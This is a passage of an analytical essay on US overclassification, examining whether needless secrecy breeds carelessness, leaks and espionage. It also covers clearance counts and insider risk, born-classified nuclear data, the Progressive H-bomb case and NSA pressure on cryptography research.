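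Hospital research supports the argument less well. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, researchers examined 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 required action. Contrary to what a perfect stamp analogy would predict, the nurses still responded quickly to some alarms. Their typical response took 10.4 minutes, but Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that they reached a child in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They also responded about twice as fast to children whose earlier alarms had needed treatment. The number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to their response time.

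The nurses had learned to ignore most alarms while still responding to the ones that mattered, much like an engineer who reads a report's title before deciding what to do with it. The evidence is mixed, however. An earlier pilot study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, found that nurses did respond more slowly after many needless alarms. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the larger study's researchers thought that years of needless alarms might matter more than a single afternoon of them. In one study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to staff silencing or ignoring alarms, though what nurses reported may differ from what they did.

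Two differences make it risky to apply these results to secrets. A nurse who reaches a healthy child knows that the alarm was false, but someone who reads a dull Secret memo can only guess that it is harmless, so it is harder to judge which documents can safely be handled carelessly. On the other hand, a cleared employee can lose a career for ignoring the rules, while a computer user who clicks past a warning is rarely punished. The experiments make it likely that needless classification causes some carelessness, but they can't show how much.

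### Papers kept at home

When classified papers turned up in the possession of President Biden, former Vice President Mike Pence and former President Trump, Goitein offered overclassification as the underlying cause of such lapses, but she treated Trump's case differently. Writing in The Nation before the special counsel on Biden's papers had finished his work, she said there was no public evidence that Biden or Pence had acted deliberately. Such accidents are so common that agencies call them "spillage" and have standard procedures for cleaning up. Biden's lawyers had reported their discovery and handed the papers over. In Trump's case, archivists noticed that documents were missing, his team failed for months to return them all and then disobeyed a subpoena, and the FBI searched his resort. Goitein concluded that he had kept the documents wilfully.

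If Biden's and Pence's papers were packed by accident, overclassification may have contributed in either of two ways. Staff are more likely to miss a few classified papers when an office is full of them. Or they may have seen the stamps and not taken them seriously, which would be erosion of respect for the rules. Finding out which happened would require asking the people who filled the boxes. Biden's case may not have been an accident, since The Bulwark noted in 2024 that investigators had also examined him for wilful mishandling.

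Overclassification is a poor explanation for what Goitein describes in Trump's case. Someone who thinks a document is trivial has no obvious reason to resist returning it. He might resist because he considers the rules illegitimate or thinks the documents are his, but the needless classification of other documents would not give him either belief.

### The Signal chat

On 15 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to post the launch and strike times of American aircraft in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The aircraft were due to attack Houthi forces in Yemen about two hours later. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom the president's national security adviser had invited.

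The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) traced the details to an email that the head of U.S. Central Command had sent the evening before, marked Secret and not to be shared with foreigners. Its investigators found that the classification followed both Obama's order and the command's guide, which lists the movement of aircraft in operations as Secret. The email did have one fault that reformers complain about: it lacked portion markings, so readers couldn't tell from the markings which lines were sensitive and which, if any, were harmless. But the times of the strikes would have been Secret even if the email had been marked correctly.

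Hegseth declined an interview but said in a written statement that he had used his authority as an original classifier to pick out "non-specific general details" that needed no classification or that he could safely declassify. The inspector general accepted that he had this authority but found that he had broken a different rule, which bans staff from doing official business on personal devices and from sending nonpublic information over unapproved apps. His spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", which Defense One (2025) contrasted with that finding.

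Hegseth's defence amounts to claiming that the details were overclassified by the time he sent them. That is hard to believe about the times when pilots would be over hostile territory. Central Command officials said they sometimes declassify details after an operation, but not usually before it is over. Burdensome rules don't explain the message either, because Hegseth was in a secure room at his home, with two aides and several secure ways to reach the other officials in the chat.

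Long exposure to trivial secrets might still have made him casual about a real one, and the investigation doesn't rule that out. Convenience is a simpler explanation. News From The States reported that eight officials told investigators he had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business.

### Leaks from the top

Hegseth apparently did not mean to inform a journalist. Officials who leak to journalists deliberately are often senior, and the Moynihan Commission thought that their leaks spread disrespect for the system. The erosion argument has the opposite order, with disrespect coming before the leaks. A junior analyst who reads a secret in the newspaper, guesses which of her superiors supplied it and sees nobody punished will expect less punishment herself. In the model, q falls, and she may become careless even if every document she handles is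 properly classified.

Senior officials leak for their own purposes, such as gaining bureaucratic advantage or floating "trial balloons", ideas released anonymously to see how people react, according to the Commission. It borrowed the phrase "instant declassification" from William Moorhead, a congressman who had chaired a House subcommittee on government information. The phrase describes a leak's practical effect, since the official marking does not change. By 1997 leaks had become "almost routine", according to the Commission's findings in Government Executive's *Panel*.

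If senior officials find leaks useful, they have a reason not to enforce the rules too strictly. Declassifying trivial information would not change that. The admiral leaks Heron's 40-metre limit because it is important and will alarm Congress, and he would gain nothing by leaking a trivial secret such as the antennas' repainting date.

Overclassification can cause leaks even if it makes no one cynical. If every document about a policy is Secret, an official who wants to explain the policy to a reporter has to choose between leaking and saying nothing useful. An employee may also take a particular secret very seriously and leak it because they object to keeping it hidden. Goitein told the Senate committee that no one had ever made a convincing case for hiding the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. She also said the Director of National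 Intelligence later conceded that it should have been public. Cutting needless secrecy would remove some of these reasons to leak, but would do little about officials who leak real secrets to win an argument.

### Spies

The argument that needless secrecy erodes respect for the rules is weakest for espionage, because a spy needs the secret to be worth something. A foreign government won't pay much for a map smuggled out in a trouser pocket if the same map is already on a police station wall. If the Heron technician came to believe that Secret stamps meant nothing, he would have less reason to think he had anything to sell.

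The Bulwark attributed a run of cases in early 2024 to overclassification, but the motives it listed did not include a loss of respect for the rules. Prosecutors accused Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, of conspiring to disclose national security information for $42,000. David Slater, an Air Force civilian, faced charges of sending secrets through a foreign dating site, where someone had probably lured him with the promise of romance. Jack Teixeira posted documents online to impress his friends, which would work only if they thought secrets were special. The article's stronger point was that heavy classification forces the government to clear more people, which gives more people the opportunity to disclose secrets.

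Motives for spying also vary with the period. The Moynihan Commission described the 1940s Soviet espionage revealed by decoded Soviet messages as mainly ideological, and thought the country had since moved far from that era. It also believed that most security breaches came from employees who passed their vetting and decided to spy later in their careers. Growing contempt for the rules could in principle contribute to that decision, but so could debt, resentment or a new political loyalty, and these also give a person a reason to contact a foreign government.

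Colleagues who lose respect for the rules might help a spy without meaning to, by leaving papers within his reach or overlooking his odd behaviour. Between 2000 and 2002, PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre on personnel security, studied the requirement that cleared staff report worrying conduct by their co-workers. It found that staff made very few reports. Indifference to security could explain this, but so could loyalty to a friend, or doubt about whether a colleague's drinking or debts are the security office's business.

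## How classification multiplies security clearances

Needless classification could weaken protection even if it never made anyone careless. Anyone whose work involves a classified document needs a clearance, and anyone with a clearance might one day betray a secret. Classifying a harmless memo can therefore increase the number of people the government has to trust. Whether this endangers important secrets depends on how many of those people can get access to them.

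### From a document to a clearance

On the hypothetical Heron radar programme, each of ten documents went to a different group of twenty readers, so two hundred people needed clearances. The person who looked after the computers that stored the repair manual also needed one, as did the person who fixed the safe.

A clearance covers a whole level of classification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) explains, so an office needs far more new clearances for its first secret than for later ones. If none of Heron's accountants has a clearance, classifying a single budget request as Secret means investigating everyone who works on it. Once they have clearances, their managers can classify another thousand budget papers at the same level without clearing anyone else.

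The same effect limits what declassification can achieve. Suppose each person on the programme works with five secrets, and a randomly distributed share f of all secrets is needlessly classified. A person can do without a clearance only if all five of his secrets are needlessly classified, which has probability f⁵. If half of all secrets are needlessly classified, releasing them would end the need for only about 3 percent of clearances. At Rodney McDaniel's estimate of 90 percent, releasing them would end the need for 59 percent of clearances. At 10 percent, the top of ISOO's range, it would end the need for one clearance in 100,000.

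Needless secrets probably cluster in particular subjects or offices, though. If the accountants handle nothing an enemy could use, declassifying all their papers would let the whole office work without clearances. Reformers could therefore eliminate more clearances by declassifying everything in one subject or office than by declassifying the same number of documents spread across many.

### Four decades of counts

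In March 1985 about 4.3 million employees of the government and its contractors held clearances, not counting the NSA and the CIA, according to *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985) by GAO, the congressional audit office. *Personnel Security*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, puts the 1993 total at more than 3.2 million.

For years after that, officials could not say how many people they had cleared. *Security Clearance Process Remains “Cumbersome”* (Aftergood, 2008) quoted the House Intelligence Committee's finding that "no one knows". John Fitzpatrick, then an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), told a House subcommittee that his staff could check whether a particular person had a clearance. The Federation of American Scientists reported that counting everyone was harder because nobody had designed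 the databases for it.

Congress now requires a yearly count of people who hold security clearances, under a law reproduced on FindLaw. Security Magazine's *4.2 Million Hold Security Clearances* (2011) reported the first count, which was more than 4.2 million for 2010. That count left out people who were eligible for access to secrets but weren't using their clearances. A later Security Magazine article gave the corrected total as 4.7 million, and the total for 2011 as 4.86 million.

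The security-cleared population peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell by more than 635,000 the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). It was just over 4 million at the end of fiscal 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4,243,937, and a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* still used fiscal 2019 figures. The newest government-wide total, from GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), is a "national security population" of about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022.

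| Date | People with clearances | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about 4.3 million, without the NSA and CIA | GAO |
| 1993 | over 3.2 million | Moynihan Commission |
| 2010 | over 4.2 million, later corrected to 4.7 million | Security Magazine |
| 2011 | 4.86 million | Security Magazine |
| 2013 | 5.1 million | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2014 | 4.5 million | Federation of American Scientists |
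| 2016 | just over 4 million | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2019 | 4.24 million | ODNI |
| 2022 | about 5.4 million, on a wider definition | GAO |

The rise from 2019 to 2022 may be smaller than it looks, because GAO's figure also includes people approved for sensitive jobs that don't involve classified information.

The data behind recent counts are also poor. For its December 2025 report, GAO examined 305 statistics that ODNI held on seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024, and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 28 statistics on the number of people with clearances, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete. Agencies have to enter some of these headcounts in two fields that should match, but five of the seven had entered different numbers.

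GAO called a figure inaccurate if it didn't match the agency's own case records, and it could not check whether those records were right. It also measured errors in percentages, which can make a small error look large. For contractors at the Agency for International Development, ODNI recorded 34 new Secret cases where the case records showed 38, and GAO counted that as an 11 percent error. The findings make it unwise to read much into a change of a few percent, but they don't show that the national total is wrong by half. The 2019 total also came from a different source, three databases from which ODNI had removed duplicates. In July 2026, GAO reported that ODNI had still not fixed the problem.

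Even rough totals show that clearances don't rise and fall in step with classification. There were only about a quarter more clearances in 2016 than in 1993, although reported classification actions had multiplied. Changes in counting explain part of that gap, but a gap would also appear if most new secrets went to people who already had clearances.

### Requests that cost nothing

Some security clearances are requested for people who do not need classified information. *Personnel Security*, a chapter of the Joint Security Commission's 1994 report, describes thousands of such requests a year. Agencies routinely asked for clearances for guards, shipyard workers, cleaners and cafeteria staff because these workers had to enter a controlled building, where they might at most glimpse something secret.

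Managers also asked for too many clearances because a request cost them nothing. Suppose a manager on the Heron programme needs ten cleared engineers and expects delays. He asks for fifteen clearances because a shortage would hold up his project. Like a clerk who stamps a harmless memo, he leaves other people to bear the burden of his caution. The investigating agency has to accept every request, so the queue grows and the next manager has a reason to ask for even more.

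The Joint Security Commission recommended charging for clearances, noting that requests to the Office of Personnel Management, which investigates civilian staff, had fallen steadily after the office began to charge. Three years later, the Moynihan Commission found that the office charged $3,425 for a standard field investigation, while the Defense Investigative Service, the largest investigating agency, was still not allowed to charge. At the civilian price, the manager's five extra requests would have cost him $17,125.

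The panel also advised agencies to request clearances only for people who needed access to classified information or technology. Most people who only needed to enter a building would get at most a check of government records and written inquiries to their former employers, schools and local police. This would shorten the queue, since many of these workers had complicated backgrounds that took a long time to investigate, but it would not stop a cleaner from picking up a paper from a desk. GAO estimated that delays in the clearance process cost the government $920 million a year in lost productivity.

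These findings weaken the argument that overclassification alone explains the number of clearances. If half the papers in a building were declassified, the cafeteria staff would still need clearances because they work near the other half. Charging for clearance requests and changing the rule on who needs a clearance to work in such buildings could reduce the number without any declassification.

### The insider arithmetic

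Suppose that one cleared person in 100,000 betrays secrets in a given year. The rate is invented for illustration, because nobody knows how many spies go undetected. The expected number of cases a year is

cases = people × rate

If one in 100,000 people with clearances betrayed secrets each year, there would be 32 cases a year among 3.2 million people, the number cleared in 1993. Among 2,000 people there would be one case every fifty years on average. The larger group would have 1,600 times as many cases at any rate, provided the rate was the same for both groups. The rates may differ, because a foreign intelligence service will try harder to recruit one of 2,000 people who all know something vital than one of three million who mostly don't.

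The total is a poor measure of the danger to any particular secret, because most of the 32 traitors could never get access to the report on jamming Heron. If 200 people can reach it, the expected number of betrayals is 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years, whether the government has cleared three million people or thirty thousand. If someone posts the report on a network where 500,000 people can open it, the expected number rises to 5 a year.

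The damage each traitor can do also depends on how many documents he can open:

documents exposed per year = people × documents each can open × rate

If each of Heron's 200 cleared staff can open all 100 of its Secret documents, they expose an expected 0.2 documents a year. If the network lets each of them open only the ten documents his work requires, the expected number falls to 0.02. Enforcing need-to-know therefore cuts exposure by nine-tenths without changing the number of clearances, while halving the number of cleared staff would cut it by half.

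People cleared because of needless secrets therefore endanger real ones only if they can see those too. The Moynihan Commission thought they often could, because agencies seldom applied need-to-know strictly outside areas such as compartments. If the commission was right, an accountant cleared for Heron's harmless budget papers might also be able to open the jamming report if it has an ordinary Secret stamp, but probably not if it is in a compartment.

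The 2014 cut shows why the total can mislead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies deliberately reviewed who still needed a clearance, and they did not have to declassify anything. The cut removed 635,000 people, but most of them had no access to secrets, and the number of people with access fell by only 164,000. Even if those 164,000 were as likely as anyone else to betray secrets, at the invented rate the cut would prevent fewer than two betrayals a year, not the roughly six implied by the total. Removing the others was still worthwhile, since agencies could have given them access later.

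In October 2019, 2.95 million people had access to classified information and another 1.29 million were eligible but did not have access, according to ODNI. Kyzer (2024), in *Clearance Reform Progress Report Shows Improvement on Key Metrics New NBIS Timelines*, reported about 5.2 million eligible people and 2.4 million with access. Her figures probably cover the Defense Department alone, because the government publishes this series only for that department in its progress reports. The number of people with access is a better measure of risk than the total number eligible, but it doesn't show which information each person can see.

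### The push to share after 2001

Agencies had widened access on purpose. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, held an American visa, but it did not ask for him to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2004 that agencies had held their information too tightly. It objected that the need-to-know rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and it urged agencies to share by default.

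The State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on the Defense Department's Secret network, where officials and soldiers in other agencies could search them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst near Baghdad, gave WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, copies of about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning's job would have required a clearance even if the government had classified far less, but it did not require access to so many cables from embassies around the world.

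Edward Snowden, who passed NSA documents to journalists in 2013, had worked for contractors as a systems administrator. Administrators maintain the computers other people use, so they can often open or copy files that they don't need to read for their own work. The NSA responded by requiring two people for some sensitive operations and announcing that it would replace most of its administrators with automated systems.

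Jack Teixeira also worked on computers, as an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped keep an intelligence unit's systems running. He posted secret documents in online chat groups until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that the unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings exposed them to more intelligence than they needed and made it harder for colleagues to question what they were reading. Supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence that was not part of his job, but some failed to report all they knew.

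A smaller national total would not have made an obvious difference in any of these cases. If the government had cleared two million people instead of four or five million, an analyst in Iraq and the administrators of Top Secret networks would still have been among them. Each leak grew large because one account gave access to so much. These cases also became public because the leakers wanted readers. A spy who sells one report may need much less access, and limits on copying would do less to stop him.

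Overclassification may still have contributed indirectly to Manning's leak. If officials needlessly classify everyday business, the people who do that business have to work on the Secret network, so more people can see anything other agencies share there. More than half of the leaked cables were unclassified, so the network was carrying a great deal that did not have to be there. This doesn't show how many users would have left the network if the government had classified less.

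### How far staffing explains the numbers

One objection to this argument is that the number of clearances depends mainly on how many people the government employs for defence. In 1993 the Defense Department accounted for 97 percent of people with Secret clearances, according to the Joint Security Commission. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) attributes the recent rise in the department's numbers to a surge in hiring for the armed forces and federal law enforcement. The council, which oversees vetting reform, adds that the figures include people who have left their jobs but remain eligible.

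Administrative changes also affect the number of cleared people, which rose by 4.2 percent in fiscal 2019. ODNI thought this might be because investigators were working through a backlog of cases.

This evidence explains why the number of clearances rises and falls from year to year. It doesn't show how many are needed, which depends on the number of staff and the share whose work involves secrets. If the Army hires 100,000 people and 70 percent of their jobs involve classified material, it needs 70,000 new clearances. If half of those jobs involve only material that doesn't need to be secret, such as maps naming well-known roads, the Army could manage with 35,000 by declassifying that material. Nobody has published an estimate of the real share of such jobs, so the effect of overclassification on the total remains unknown.

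### What vetting can do

Vetting is meant to make cleared people less likely than others to betray secrets. If better vetting halved the rate in the example, 3.2 million people would produce 16 cases a year instead of 32. Vetting would have to cut the rate by a factor of 1,600 to reach the 0.02 cases a year expected from 2,000 people.

Initial vetting is unlikely to catch most spies, because it rejects few people and many spies start spying only after they are cleared. A 1993 study by PERSEREC, the personnel security research centre, found that over 96 percent of the Defense Department's clearance decisions were favourable. When the Joint Security Commission reported in 1994, the department was supposed to reinvestigate people with Secret clearances every ten years but was managing to do so only every fifteen.

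The number of people who need clearances also limits how thoroughly agencies can vet each one. In the early 1990s, many soldiers received Secret clearances after little more than a check of government records. The Joint Security Commission wanted to add written inquiries and a credit check, which would have raised the cost per person from $48 to $72. A full field investigation, with interviews of neighbours and employers, cost $3,425 at the civilian rate. At that rate, investigating 2,000 people would have cost less than $7 million, while investigating 3.2 million would have cost about $11 billion. Agencies spent $326 million on all background investigations in 1993.

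The government now monitors clearance holders through automated checks called continuous vetting. Computers search records for warning signs such as a criminal charge, and an alert prompts investigators to look further. According to Defense One (2025), David Cattler, then director of the agency that does most of the government's background investigations, said in December 2024 that it had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders. In June 2026 the agency retired periodic reinvestigations with few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council still rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

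A computer can search four million records as easily as 2,000, but people have to follow up the alerts. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Continuous vetting finds problems that nobody had reported, but it should be better at finding debts and arrests than at finding an employee who has changed his mind about his country or wants to show off to his friends.

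### Sharing without opening everything

Tighter access could bring back the intelligence-sharing failures that preceded the 2001 attacks. An analyst tracking a hijacker may need a cable from an embassy she has never dealt with, and nobody can put her on the list of readers before the connection is known. If she has to prove her need before she can search, she may never learn that the cable exists.

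She needs to search widely, but not to copy everything she searches. She would take almost 23 years to read 250,000 cables at thirty a day. A network could let her search them all and open the ones that look relevant, while recording what she opens and blocking or questioning any request to copy thousands. This limit would have obstructed Manning far more than it would obstruct her. Administrators need a different safeguard because they may be able to switch the limit off, which is why the NSA turned to requiring a second person.

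Limits on copying have drawbacks. Some analysts need large collections, for instance to look for patterns with software, so a security officer has to distinguish their requests from a thief's. A patient thief can also stay under the limit. At thirty documents a day, he could take nearly 11,000 in a year, probably choosing the most valuable ones.

Classifying less would let officials share information with people outside secret networks, which network controls can't do. Many of the people who might have used a warning in 2001, such as local police and airline staff, had no clearances and no accounts on those networks. Officials can send such people an unclassified name or description without clearing anyone.

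## What happened when whole fields of science were classified

An official who classifies the minimum detection height of the hypothetical Heron radar makes one fact secret. Wholesale classification makes a whole field or class of objects secret by default, so that someone has to act before any part of it can become public. The United States has treated nuclear weapons this way since 1946. At the end of the 1970s, the head of the NSA wanted similar powers over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Nuclear weapons work needs rare materials and huge factories, while anyone with a pencil and a computer can do cryptography, a difference that matters for secrecy.

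### Secret without a decision

Under the Atomic Energy Act, "all data concerning" atomic weapons and their materials are born classified as Restricted Data, no matter who produced them or whether that person had ever seen a secret. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. According to a magazine article quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), officials once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

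The Act punishes people who pass on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, but it does not forbid possessing the data. It also lets the government ask a court to block such disclosures in advance.

In practice, most people who handle nuclear secrets check classification guides to see what is secret, as other officials do. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department had more than 50 headquarters guides and about 800 local ones. Being "born classified" matters most for new information that no guide covers. An engineer in a weapons laboratory has to treat such information as secret until someone releases it.

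In the 1990s, 80 to 90 percent of the Department of Energy's classification decisions were made under the Act. That share doesn't prove overclassification, because the department designed and built nuclear weapons, but the secrecy had spread well beyond the weapons. The department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes how this happened with the size of the stockpile. When the country had few bombs, officials considered the number so sensitive that they hesitated to write it down even in Top Secret documents. To protect it, they also classified most of the information that could help someone estimate it, including production rates, unit costs and the power levels of reactors. The number became much less sensitive once the stockpile had grown to tens of thousands, but officials kept protecting both the number and the related information.

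This secrecy also affected residents near weapons plants, who wanted to know what the plants had released into the air and water. The Department of Energy eventually declared all information on health, safety and the environment unclassified in principle. Much of it stayed unavailable because it was in documents that also contained secrets, and the department had generally classified whole documents without marking which parts were sensitive. The department held about 280 million classified pages, by its own very uncertain estimate. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) calculated that reviewing them would take almost 9,000 person-years, which works out at roughly 125 pages per reviewer per working day. The department was also creating new classified documents faster than it released old ones.

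### High fences around narrow areas

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, urged the department to build "high fences around narrow areas" by guarding a few sharply defined subjects very strictly and reducing or ending secrecy around the rest. It said that anyone who wanted to keep a subject classified should have to show that the benefits of secrecy clearly outweighed its costs. The council also wanted a regulation against abusing classification, because the executive order banned using secrecy to hide embarrassment but no such rule covered nuclear information.

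The department's own review, led by Albert Narath, reached similar conclusions two years later. Some members of Narath's group had clearance to read the secrets they were judging, so outsiders' ignorance can't explain its findings. The group wrote that born classification by its nature encourages overclassification. It recommended changing the law's wording from "all data concerning" weapons to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning" them, so that someone would have to decide what to restrict. The group thought the old rule had made sense when nobody knew where nuclear research might lead, but that four decades of work had made it possible to say what was dangerous.

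The group also wanted the Secretary to be able to reclassify information after releasing it, and meant this to encourage releases. Officials who can't reverse a mistaken release have a strong reason to avoid making one, so they keep too much classified. The remedy is limited, because reclassifying a document doesn't retrieve the copies that foreign governments have already made.

Narath's group proposed declassifying information on 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. These figures don't mean that the group wanted more secrecy than before, because they don't show how many pages each topic covers. The group argued that stronger protection would be practical if fewer people handled less material, which is the converse of the dilution argument. Its report also showed that, although the law covered the whole field, military staff who had passed little more than a check of government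 records could get access to most of the material the group considered most sensitive.

Congress has not changed the wording, and Zhang and Henderson still describe the rule as in force. The department's earlier *Classification Policy Study*, which officials sent to the Federation of American Scientists in 1993, had also recommended ending automatic classification.

### The hydrogen bomb article

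In January 1978 Howard Morland, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, began trying to work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Morland (2005) recalls that he read encyclopedias and interviewed physicists. The Progressive, a political magazine, gave him $500 for travel, and he toured six of the seven factories that made bomb components. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had for years challenged his political science graduate students to find the secret, and none had succeeded. By December Morland had a drawing that he thought was ready to publish.

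An editor sent the drawings to Rathjens, who sent them to Washington. In March 1979 federal judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of the article. He believed this was the first time an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

The magazine argued that all the information was already public. The government conceded that some of it was, but said the danger came from bringing certain concepts together for the first time. Leading physicists disagreed about the need for secrecy. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime bomb, said in an affidavit that he didn't believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the concepts. According to Morland, Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, was on record as wanting to declassify the whole subject.

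Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because building one would take a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys". He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic step in their work on the chain reaction and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year, so an idea that seems obvious afterwards can still be worth hiding. His ruling also gives an example that points the other way, that of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

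Warren's main reason was that one possible mistake was much worse than the other. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage a basic freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. Officials who classify documents weigh their mistakes in the same way, except that the loss they fear is a reprimand. When the feared loss is as large as nuclear war, this reasoning can justify secrecy even if the chance of harm is tiny. It also assumes that the court's order will keep the information secret.

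The court order against The Progressive did not keep the secret from getting out. In April, four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government itself had released classified information in the case. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to Parker's later account, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (2009). In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons laboratory's report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, who had been piecing together the secret himself, described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed Hansen's letter in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's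 article in its November issue.

The lawsuit also helped Morland improve his work. Some of the ideas that the government had tried to suppress were wrong, and he corrected them with help from press reports, an anonymous letter and censored versions of the secret court papers. The magazine published his corrections a month after the article. In a public affidavit, Defense Secretary Harold Brown also confirmed that the article described the basic principles correctly "in general". Until then, a foreign scientist could not have known whether to trust an activist's guess. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that the department's own rules forbade its experts to confirm or deny such articles. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper article from that week, reported that officials were also angry about leaks from their secret filings.

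The case is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than it first appears. A student from Oak Ridge, where the government had a bomb component factory, gave Morland his first clue. A veteran of the wartime project gave him the decisive one by commenting on a drawing in an encyclopedia. Neither needed to hand over a document. Morland found the broad idea by combining public sources with small hints from people close to the programme, so securing more documents would not have stopped him.

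The Energy Department nevertheless told the committee that the law had been effective, because the court had enforced it, and blamed the publication on "unfortunate factual developments". Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the law "didn't suppress the information". When he suggested that the threat of using the law might be the department's real weapon, its lawyer said this might well be true. The threat had little effect on an editor who wanted a test case, though such a threat can keep a cautious scientist quiet.

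### Codes and the universities

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone in the United States outside government studied cryptography. Then computers created a need to protect banking and personal records, and university mathematicians began to publish on the subject. The NSA, which reads foreign messages, had reason to worry that published research might teach foreign governments to write better codes. It also protects American messages, and an outsider might discover and publish the principles behind its equipment.

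No law made cryptography born classified, so officials used laws written for other purposes, such as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defence agency believes that publishing a private invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the agency can have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep it secret. There were 3,435 orders in force in summer 1951, and between 4,100 and 5,100 for most of the 1960s and 1970s. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified.

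These orders could outlast their purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on an application for tiles that absorb radar waves. The tiles were also classified, so the manufacturer couldn't throw away the scrap, and by 1970 it had 27,000 pounds waiting to be destroyed. Melting it down would have cost the Air Force about $650,000, and the furnace would have become classified too, because some of the metal would have stuck to its walls. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

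In the late 1970s the Patent Office issued two such orders on cryptographic inventions at the NSA's request. One covered a cipher device that George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied to patent. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, later called that order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no procedure for challenging it. After the press took up the case, Inman set up a review committee, which found the order unjustified.

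The other invention, a device by Carl Nicolai and three colleagues, scrambled radio conversations. Members of the new committee disagreed about whether to keep it secret, so Inman approved the order himself. Where there was uncertainty, he said, "we should err on the side of national security." Review had corrected a clear mistake, but the rule was still to favor secrecy in doubtful cases.

Researchers also felt pressure over publication and money. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineers' institute threatening scientists with prosecution under the export laws if they discussed their cryptography research. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. In 1980 the National Science Foundation offered to fund only the part of a proposal by Leonard Adleman that did not interest the NSA. The next day Inman called to say the NSA wanted to fund the work. Adleman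 told a reporter that he would not accept. He feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his money if he objected.

Inman denied that the NSA was suppressing scholarship and said that stopping outside research would be "a disservice to everyone". But he thought the government had too little power over such research. Science reported that he wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which could classify any American's work on nuclear weapons.

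He didn't get it. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed a voluntary system in which researchers could show the NSA their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even voluntary review. The government strictly limited exports of strong encryption until around 2000, when it relaxed most of the limits, but research within the country stayed open.

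Secret work at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, shows what a wider ban might have achieved. Around 1970 James Ellis thought of a way for people to exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. GCHQ kept both ideas secret, but in 1977 Adleman, Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir found essentially the same method at MIT and published it. The method had stayed secret for about four years. GCHQ did not publicly claim the discovery until 1997.

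Some cryptographic secrets lasted longer. By 1974 IBM designers knew a powerful method for attacking ciphers and had strengthened the new federal encryption standard against it, but they kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Shamir and Eli Biham published the same method in 1990. During those sixteen years the NSA may have gained an advantage over countries whose codes were vulnerable, although no public record shows how much it used the method.

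### What secrecy does to the research itself

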